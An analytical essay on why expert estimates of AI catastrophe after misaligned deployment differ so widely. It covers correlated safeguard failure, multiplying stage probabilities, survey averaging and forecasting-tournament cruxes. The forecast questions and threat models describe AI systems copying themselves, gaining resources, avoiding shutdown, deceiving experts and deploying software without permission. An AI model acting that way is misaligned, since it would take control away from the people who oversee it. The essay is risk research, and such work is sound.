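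P(C|M) = r · (1 − c) + (1 − r) · (1 − c)ⁿ

The table uses three chances throughout.

| Probability of a shared cause (r) | Optimist (c = 0.9) | Pessimist (c = 0.3) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 34% | 343 |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 38% | 35 |
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 52% | 10 |
| 1 | 10% | 70% | 7 |

If the safeguards always fail together instead of independently, the optimist's estimate rises 100-fold, but the pessimist's only doubles. Even a 10% chance of a shared cause raises the optimist's estimate 11-fold. An optimist who reaches 0.1% by relying on several moderately good safeguards therefore has to be confident that they won't fail for the same reason. Someone who thinks a single safeguard is 99.9% reliable doesn't need that assumption.

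Being unsure about c has a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that c is 0.99 and a 20% chance that it is 0.54. Their estimate should be about 1.9%, because nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that people are bad at correction in general. Putting their average c of 0.9 into the formula would give only 0.1%.

Correlation can widen or narrow the gap, depending on what is correlated. Estimates spread further apart if each expert is consistently optimistic or consistently pessimistic across the stages. The gap narrows if failures at different stages tend to happen together and experts account for this, because the lowest estimates then rise the most.

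### Does dividing an argument into stages push estimates down?

Some researchers think low estimates partly result from multiplying the probabilities of several stages. Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares suspects it explains much of Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5%. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to put each stage near 50%. Multiplying n such stages gives roughly 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith used both a three-premise and a six-premise version of his argument, and Soares noted that 5% falls between those two figures.

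Splitting an argument into more stages shouldn't change its overall probability. If we split a stage with a probability of 50% into two, the new probabilities have to multiply to 50%, so they might be about 71% each. Someone who gives both of them 50% has halved the estimate without learning anything. Soares argued that later stages often deserve very high probabilities for this reason, and that people avoid giving them because such numbers sound overconfident.

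Forecasters may also fail to update as they go down the list. Each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, which is evidence about the later ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of six stages has a 90% probability, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 10% probability. Each stage viewed alone has a 50% probability, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The correct answer is 27%, 17 times higher. Once the first stage has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second stage should get 82%, the third 89% and the rest about 90%.

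Soares tested this on himself by giving 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-stage version of Carlsmith's argument, which multiply to 77%. He predicted that his answers for the six stages would give a lower total, and they gave 69%. His estimate fell by eight percentage points, a factor of only 1.1, even though he was watching for the problem. Someone who hedged by answering 50% at every stage would get an estimate one-eighth as large from six stages as from three.

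Carlsmith answered that some arguments do need many things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone assessing that prediction should multiply the probabilities of its parts. He thought the skill lies in working out how many separate claims an argument contains, and that the argument about AI contains at least two or three. Advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real difficulty, and people have to fail to deal with it.

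He agreed that common causes matter, and suggested that a good argument would turn them into premises, such as a sudden rise in AI abilities, general incompetence in society's response, or the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most of these questions. But he doubted that all the premises are connected in the world. For instance, the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds to it.

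Soares's point about hedging can explain the gap between experts only if some of them hedge more than others. If everyone drifted towards 50% at every stage, their totals would all move towards the same figure. But different habits could produce a large gap even between two people with much the same picture of the world, if one treats 50% as the cautious answer and the other, having worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, is willing to write 95%.

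### Survival can also require several things

Multiplying probabilities can also produce a pessimistic estimate if the stages are conditions for survival. Soares imagined someone who thinks humanity will make it to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he made clear weren't his own numbers, gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He objected that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on a whole chain of conditions, so that the failure of any one of them meant survival.

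Carlsmith also wrote a version in terms of survival, but it had the same structure, in which catastrophe is avoided if any premise fails. Soares thought this version could help with the effects of wording but not with the multiple-stage problem.

Carlsmith replied that Soares's example depends mainly on the claim that humanity needs all three things. Humanity surely has some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a less competent research community that solves an easy version of the problem, and each of those exceptions adds to the 22.5%.

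Lifland made a related criticism by comparing the problem to a strategy board game, in which a good player thinks about "win conditions", positions strong enough to make victory likely. For advanced AI, he thought, a win condition would be a fairly stable state in which nobody will deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to think about whether a particular system or set of systems will cause a catastrophe, which Lifland thought makes it hard to take into account how many developers there might be.

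The number of developers can make a large difference to an estimate. Suppose 20 developers each have a 5% chance, independently, of deploying a dangerously misaligned system. The chance that at least one does is 64%. Someone who thinks about a typical developer may consider such a deployment unlikely, while someone who thinks about all 20 considers it likely. The same arithmetic applies after deployment if there are many misaligned systems and people have to stop every one.

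Carlsmith agreed that a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important and that his report could have emphasised it more. But he thought asking about good futures in general would be too broad, because it would also cover misuse of aligned systems, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI.

### Direct estimates and products

If the multiple-stage objection is right, people's direct estimates of the total probability should be higher than the products of their stage estimates. We can check this for some of Carlsmith's reviewers and for a survey in the essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. The survey had 42 respondents from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

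| | Direct estimate | Product of stages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Garfinkel | about 2% | 0.4% | 5 |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 1% | 0.2% | 5 |
| Survey, all respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% | 1.2 |
| Survey, self-described experts | 39.1% | 29.6% | 1.3 |

None of these figures is conditional on misaligned deployment. The first three rows give the overall risk by 2070. The survey rows are conditional on someone inventing AGI and have no deadline.

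In every row the direct estimate is higher than the product, as the objection predicts. The ratio of direct estimate to product is largest for the people with the lowest estimates, so using direct estimates narrows the gap. The products for Kokotajlo and the superforecasters differ by a factor of about 220, but their direct estimates differ by a factor of 65. In this comparison, multiplying stages accounts for roughly half an order of magnitude in a gap of more than two orders of magnitude.

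The comparison has some weaknesses. The products for the superforecasters and the survey come from multiplying group averages, not any one person's answers. A direct estimate can also include catastrophes that the listed stages don't cover. Lifland's six answers multiply to 30%, for example, but he put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI at 35–40%.

We also can't tell which number is better just because the product and the direct estimate differ. Soares would say that dividing the claim into stages made the product too low. Carlsmith has pointed out that people who don't divide up a claim can overlook how many things have to go wrong, in which case the direct estimate is too high.

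### *'Dissolving' AI Risk*

The essay containing the survey reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Soares. Its author argues that people overestimate AI risk because they multiply single best guesses and ignore their uncertainty about each one. The author entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had put the risk of catastrophe if AGI is invented at 15%. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

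The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations when plausible-looking estimates suggest there should be many. They argued that uncertainty about the inputs to these estimates can make the average number of civilisations large even if there is a good chance that ours is the only one.

The essay applied this to AI using the 42 respondents' estimates for six stages modelled on Carlsmith's. A computer then built 5,000 imaginary forecasts, each by picking one respondent's estimate at random for each stage and multiplying the six together. More than half of the forecasts were below 3%, but about one in twenty was above 50%.

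A smaller example shows why so many products are low. Suppose there are three stages, and for each one half of the respondents answer 0.9 and half answer 0.1. Picking one answer at random for each stage gives eight equally likely combinations. One combination multiplies to 72.9%, three to 8.1%, three to 0.9% and one to 0.1%. The mean is 12.5%, but half of the products are below 1%. A single low answer sharply reduces the product, and high answers at later stages can't raise it again because multiplying by a probability never increases a product.

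The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, found by averaging the log-odds of the 5,000 forecasts and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts is about 9.6%, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate by a factor of about six.

The right average depends on the question. If one person is unsure which of several risk levels is correct, their probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of those levels, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. Their probability of catastrophe is then about 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. An insurer who based premiums on the 3% figure would expect to lose a lot of money.

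The case for the geometric mean is stronger when we combine different people's forecasts of the same probability. The ordinary mean of 0.1% and 0.001% is about 0.05%, so it largely ignores how confident the second forecaster is. The author considers both averages defensible and mildly prefers the geometric one, but thinks the distribution matters more than any average. For example, a funder might plan separately for a low-risk world and a high-risk world, and pay for research into which one we live in.

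Another objection is that random picking treats a person's answers at different stages as unrelated. The expert who gives 0.9 at all six stages has a total of 53%, and the one who gives 0.5 has a total of 1.6%, so the mean is 27%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean falls to 12%, because most of the imaginary forecasts combine answers from both experts in ways that neither believes.

The author accepts that the method works badly when answers are correlated. Multiplying each respondent's own answers, with no mixing, gives an ordinary mean of about 17% and a geometric mean of 2.3%. Mixing removes the positive covariance between stages, which lowers the ordinary mean by nearly half. It changes the geometric mean much less, so most of the fall to 1.6% comes from the choice of average.

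The result is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When the author removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers at each stage, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. And the calculation uses differences between the 42 respondents as a stand-in for uncertainty about the world, but the wide scatter in their answers doesn't show that the true probabilities are equally scattered.

The stage answers are more useful than the headline figure for estimating the chance of catastrophe after misaligned deployment. The average answers to the last three stages multiply to 42% for all respondents and 59% for self-described experts. The two groups differ most about disempowerment (57% against 76%), which accounts for about 62% of the gap between their six-stage products on a logarithmic scale. The respondents chose to answer a survey about AI risk, so the figures probably don't represent experts in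 general.

### Routes that a single chain leaves out

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages counts only catastrophes that pass through every stage, so the result is too low if there are other routes, even when each probability is correct. Carlsmith acknowledged that his premises miss some routes, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity. If he is right that these make up no more than half of the risk from misaligned power-seeking, including them would at most double his estimate, a small change compared with a gap of two or three orders of magnitude.

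He also thought that nearly any story of existential catastrophe would include a trillion dollars of damage, so requiring that stage would exclude very little of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki give a reason to question this. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster or more reliable, until nobody has the knowledge or institutions to take those decisions back. Each step could be reasonable, and the economy could prosper throughout. If the loss of control became permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe with no large disaster before it.

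Their division of the total is useful here, because it turns on whether a civilisation-scale disaster happens. If D stands for such a disaster, the same division of the conditional estimate is

P(C|M) = P(D|M) · P(C|M and D) + P(C and not D|M)

A single chain of stages that runs through a disaster leaves out routes to existential catastrophe that don't involve one. In an invented example, a sceptic gives a misaligned deployment a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the disaster a 1% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, for a total of 0.1%. A pessimist gives 60% and 50%, for a total of 30%. If both add a 2% chance of gradual disempowerment without a disaster, their estimates become 2.1% and 32%. The gap shrinks from 300-fold to about 15-fold because the same addition raises a small estimate by a much larger proportion. A very low estimate of catastrophe given misaligned AI therefore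 requires low probabilities for every route.

Only some of the omitted routes belong in the conditional estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki also discuss people who deliberately use AI to do harm, organisations that deploy it carelessly, and competition that leads developers to weaken their safeguards. Misuse of an obedient system adds to the overall risk but not to the conditional estimate. Careless organisations and competition can make a misaligned deployment both more likely and harder to correct. Gradual disempowerment counts if the systems that take over the decisions are misaligned, but not if they are doing what their developers and users want.

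Better safeguards can even raise a conditional estimate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an intervention may mostly prevent disasters people would have recovered from anyway. Suppose 10 of 100 possible disasters are permanent, and a new safeguard prevents 80 of the other 90. The chance that a disaster is permanent rises from 10% to 50%, although the number of permanent disasters hasn't changed. Similarly, if developers get better at catching misaligned systems before deployment, the misaligned systems they still deploy may be those that hide their aims best. Someone who expects good screening could then have a low overall estimate and a high conditional one.

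Missing routes are also a problem in engineering. In probabilistic risk assessment, which is common in the nuclear and aerospace industries, engineers map the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely each one is. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that AI systems are harder to assess this way because they can fail in new ways that assessors haven't mapped. Assessors also can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a power grid.

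Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there is little historical data. Multiplying stages widens these bands. If an expert can estimate the probability of each of three stages only within a factor of ten, the product is known only within a factor of 1,000, so two people could differ by three orders of magnitude while both stay within the bands.

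## Forecasting tournaments, structured debate and surveys

Differences at each stage can compound into very different totals, but this doesn't explain why people differ at each stage, or whether they would still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied both questions, first with a large tournament and then with a two-month debate between people it chose for their opposing views. Most of the resulting figures are overall estimates for the period up to 2100, and don't assume that a misaligned AI has been deployed. A few assume that AI has already misbehaved, or has shown that it could, and these come closest to estimating the risk of catastrophe given misaligned AI.

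### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Roughly half were superforecasters. The rest were experts, including AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

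Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates tend to assume these risks are large enough to matter, but that people rarely state the beliefs they start from. He wanted the tournament to make those beliefs explicit, and acknowledged that both groups might be wrong.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These estimates differ by a factor of about eight, a little less than one order of magnitude. Neither is conditional on misalignment.

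Both groups also estimated the probability of a broader AI catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period. The medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This method is rough, but it suggests that the groups had similar views on how likely such a catastrophe would be to end in extinction and differed mainly on how likely AI was to cause one.

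Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk in the tournament, although the difference was largest for AI. Some of the gap on AI may therefore come from a general difference between the two groups. For example, people who think a threat is serious may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The two groups' estimates also overlapped. Two of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and later joined the sceptics in the institute's follow-up study.

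### Forecasters' record on AI

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four tests of AI. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

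| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On average, the superforecasters gave the four AI results a 9.7% chance, while the experts gave them 24.6%. This is some evidence that the superforecasters expect AI to advance too slowly, but the four results come from one fast-moving field, so they are close to a single piece of evidence. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million,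 and the true figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute found no sign that the more accurate forecasters agreed with one another about long-term risk, which would have been a reason to give their estimates more weight. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This is a weak test because only 38 questions had resolved, but more will resolve in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

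Even a good record on these questions would provide little direct evidence about what happens after a misaligned system is deployed. A forecaster can correctly predict how fast AI improves and still be wrong about how well people would contain a system that turned against them.

### Eight weeks of structured debate

After the tournament, some commentators suspected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023, the institute tested these explanations through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

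The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited eleven worried participants whom it expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and many had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

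Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, and each had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might change their minds.

The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to 167, still more than two orders of magnitude. The sceptics' highest forecast was below the worried group's lowest both at the start (3% against 4%) and at the end (2% against 2.4%).

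Some of this small change came from events outside the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators had started to pay attention. Only one mentioned learning something about a standard argument, which draws on the rate at which other species died out after humans arrived.

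Poor understanding of the other side doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did. The sceptics could explain why AI systems might seek power whatever their goals, and the worried participants could explain why killing everyone would be hard. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, since someone can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

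The institute recruited people from opposite ends of the range of opinion, so the 250-fold gap between their medians is partly a result of recruitment and doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general. The eightfold gap in the tournament is a better guide to how two broad groups differ, although it covers only extinction. Recruitment may also have made agreement less likely, because the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one tournament designed to encourage persuasion.

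### How to score a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of the best into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions that people spent about an hour on. Nearly all the questions had a deadline around 2030. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of existential catastrophe if it was. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

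A good crux must have a large effect on someone's estimate and a reasonable chance of going either way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant whose estimate is 25% and who thinks the crux question has a 20% chance of resolving yes. The estimate would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. Weighted by their chances, these average 25%, the original estimate, as in the earlier example of a sceptic.

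The score measures how much uncertainty the answer should remove. For a probability p, uncertainty is

H(p) = −p · log₁₀ p − (1 − p) · log₁₀(1 − p)

This is zero when someone is certain either way and highest at 50%. If q is the chance of a yes, the value of the question is

V = H(p) − [q · H(p if yes) + (1 − q) · H(p if no)]

In the example, the participant's uncertainty starts at 0.244. It would fall to 0.101 if the answer were yes and rise to 0.264 if it were no, for a weighted average of about 0.232. Learning the answer would therefore reduce the uncertainty by about 0.013 on average, which gives the question a score of 5%. Learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe would remove all the uncertainty and score 100%.

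The percentage is more useful than the raw score for comparing the groups. Someone at 0.1% has an uncertainty of only 0.0034, about 70 times less than someone at 25%, so no question can have a high raw score for a sceptic. For each participant's best question, the median score was 5.3% of the maximum in the worried group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Even the best questions for 2030 would leave most of the typical participant's uncertainty about 2100 in place.

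The median participant in each group gave a zero to several popular topics, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the US government would require testing of AI before deployment. Both groups also gave a zero to whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations that AI models pursue sub-goals useful for almost any aim. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, or too vague to judge.

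For each group, the best question with a 2030 deadline was whether people who reason like its members would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Nanda, halved their estimates, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster came to put AI extinction at 5% or more. Participants probably expected people they trusted to change their minds only because of good new evidence, and the two groups trusted different people to recognise it.

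### The crux about dangerous capabilities

A question can be informative for two people without bringing their views closer together, so the researchers also calculated how much each answer would narrow or widen the disagreement in all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant.

The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together, this was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs.

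The researchers illustrate its effect with one middling pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. A yes would move them to about 0.22% and 30.5%, further apart in percentage points, and a no would move them to about 0.20% and 19.4%. A no is more likely, and the expected reduction in disagreement, by the study's measure, is about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

Most of that reduction would come from the worried participant becoming less worried after years without the expected abilities. A yes would shrink the ratio between the groups' estimates more. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, while the worried group's median would be 25%, leaving a 25-fold gap. But the median sceptic saw only a 1% chance of a yes, so this possibility adds little to the expected change. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of a yes was 25%.

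We also can't add the 5% from this crux to the effects of the others, because the answers are probably related. If AI can copy itself, for example, it is more likely that AI also writes and releases new AI. Nobody asked participants how they would react to several answers at once, so a combination of cruxes might close much more of the gap than any single one, or only slightly more.

The crux question has a deadline of 31 December 2030, so it can't resolve as no before then. An earlier yes would need an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities, which goes further than reporting that a system broke a rule or resisted an instruction. How much further depends on the wording. A reader of the institute's summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether a system would pass by renting computers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever someone shut one down, or whether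 it would have to break into secure private computing centres, which the reader thought much harder.

The question concerns abilities, so a yes wouldn't show that anyone had deployed a misaligned system. One sceptic pointed out that models might barely have these abilities and might never use them outside a test, and that people might respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some worried participants said a yes would slightly reassure them, because it would mean evaluators had caught the problem in time.

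### Long-term expectations

With so little of the gap explained by events before 2030, Rosenberg and colleagues looked at what participants expected later. They identified four drivers of disagreement:

- how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
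- how well society would respond to the danger.

The second driver mostly affects the chance that a misaligned AI is deployed, while the last two mostly affect what happens afterward. Slow progress lowers estimates of the risk by 2100 because it leaves less time for a catastrophe. The researchers drew these drivers from participants' forecasts and explanations and didn't measure how much of the gap each one accounts for.

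Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI that is better than humans at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the worried group 88%. But they differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

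The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need humans and that robots would lag behind AI's thinking abilities. They gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the worried group.

Some of the 405-year difference may come from how people read the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people followed the advice of systems that served their interests, or if people gradually merged with AI. Not all participants regarded displacement as a bad outcome.

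**Agreement over 1,000 years.** The groups were much closer on the wider set of severe harms mentioned earlier, which runs from very low human well-being to extinction. The medians for each period were:

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because the figures are medians. The first row separates the effect of the wider set of harms from that of the longer period. The groups' estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 250-fold apart. Widening the set of harms while keeping the same deadline reduced the gap to less than 5-fold, and extending the period to 1,000 years reduced it to 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from counting more kinds of harm.

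The wider set includes harm from people misusing AI, so this isn't agreement about misalignment. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that misuse would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the worried group's figure, so misuse may make up much of the sceptics' 7.6%.

**Extinction by cause.** The same survey asked separately about different routes to extinction by 2100, which shows more directly where the groups disagree.

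| Route to extinction by 2100 | Worried group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| Humans cause it by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The medians add up to about 15.5% for the worried group and 0.06% for the sceptics, a 258-fold difference, although adding medians gives only an approximate total. Without misuse, the totals are 15% and 0.03%, a 500-fold difference, because misuse makes up about half of the sceptics' total but only 3% of the worried group's. Comparing the two groups' overall extinction estimates therefore understates how much they disagree about AI that acts against people's wishes.

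Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive also explains little of the gap. Dividing each estimate by the probability that it arrives (15% by 88%, and 0.03% by 90%) gives 17% and 0.033%, so the ratio hardly changes. The disagreement must come from what powerful AI would be like, how people would use it, or what would happen if it went wrong.

### Estimates that assume something has gone wrong

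None of these studies included a question on the probability of catastrophe given misaligned deployment. The nearest figures come from cruxes in which AI shows dangerous abilities or does something its developers didn't want. The table gives each group's median probability that the event happens by 2030, then its median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it does.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: worried, sceptics | Estimate if it happens: worried, sceptics | Ratio of estimates |
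|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 1% | 25 |
| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 15%, 5% | 18%, 0.22% | 82 |
| Unasked, an AI writes software that is better at writing AI, and deploys it without permission | 10%, 2% | 30%, 0.21% | 143 |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 0.20% | 150 |
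| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5%, 0.25% | 17%, 1.3% | 13 |

The gap is smaller in every row than the original 250-fold, but it is always at least tenfold. Even if AI had twice killed many people, the median sceptic would put the chance of existential catastrophe at just over 1%. If these answers are a fair guide, much of the gap comes from disagreement about what happens after AI starts to misbehave. Most of the gap between Carlsmith and Good Judgment's superforecasters came from the same disagreement.

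There are reasons for caution in using these figures as conditional estimates. People would have survived and noticed each event, so the figures leave out any misaligned system that succeeds before anyone sees a warning. An attempt to disable a system also means that someone is already trying to correct the problem. The figures are also still limited to outcomes by 2100.

People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects AI to be dangerous might take resistance to shutdown to mean a system defying powerful governments, while someone who thinks danger unlikely might picture a minor incident that technically meets the criteria. The two could agree on how likely catastrophe would be after each kind of incident and still give very different conditional estimates.

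Participants could also interpret the condition in two ways. They could estimate how much the event itself would change the risk, or consider what they could infer about the world if it happened. Most seem to have done the latter. For example, a law restricting AI might reduce the danger but still be a worrying sign, because governments might pass it only after something alarming happened.

The institute asked about deadly AI incidents twice, with different wording, once as a ten-minute forecast and once as a longer exercise. In the quick version, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37%, and the sceptics' was 0.32%, a 116-fold difference. In the longer version, the medians were 17% and 1.3%, a 13-fold difference. The worried group went from seeing the incidents as a bad sign to seeing them, on balance, as a good one, though individual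 answers in that group still ranged from 6% to 90%.

The question about copying, resources and shutdown also appeared twice, with slightly different wording. The worried group put the chance of a yes at 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. The ratio between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe given a yes fell from 80 to 25. With only 11 people in each group, a few changed answers can move a median a long way. But because asking again changed the ratio by about a factor of three, some of the gap in conditional estimates may come from how people answer unfamiliar questions rather than from settled beliefs.

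Participants also sometimes mispredicted their own reactions. The worried group mostly expected new AI policies to have little effect on their estimates, but several members lowered their forecasts during the project because governments had started paying attention.

A sceptic's overall forecast limits how high their estimate of catastrophe given misaligned AI can be, and the limit depends on how likely they think superintelligence is. One sceptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought some other sceptics would find this high. Suppose someone accepts that 15% for superintelligent AI and puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%. If they are certain that superintelligence will arrive by then, their estimate of catastrophe given a superintelligence that wants everyone dead can be at most about 0.7%. If they give superintelligence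 only a 5% chance of arriving by then, that estimate can be as high as 13%.

The second case may be closer to what some sceptics believe. One of them said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. A low estimate for 2100 can therefore come from someone who expects slow progress but would be quite worried about a very capable misaligned system. The sceptics' answers about 2030 don't show whether they hold this view, because the events they were asked about involve much weaker systems.

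### What a wider survey of AI experts adds

The participants in the debate knew the arguments well, which isn't true of everyone who works on AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field opens with two well-known researchers at opposite ends of P(doom), an informal name for someone's overall probability of an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers the risk effectively zero. Field asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements, so the survey provides no probabilities and doesn't directly measure how far their estimates differ.

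Field found two clusters of belief. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the other saw AI as an agent that might escape control. They tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

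The table gives average agreement with four of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
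| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation and control drives, but they disagree sharply about switching AI off. This fits the evidence that people disagree more about correcting AI than about how likely it is to have misaligned goals. The support is weak because the sample contained only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. The groups also differ on whether AI will have goals at all, which is hard to reconcile with their similar answers about self-preservation.

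Many respondents didn't know the basic terms of AI safety. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

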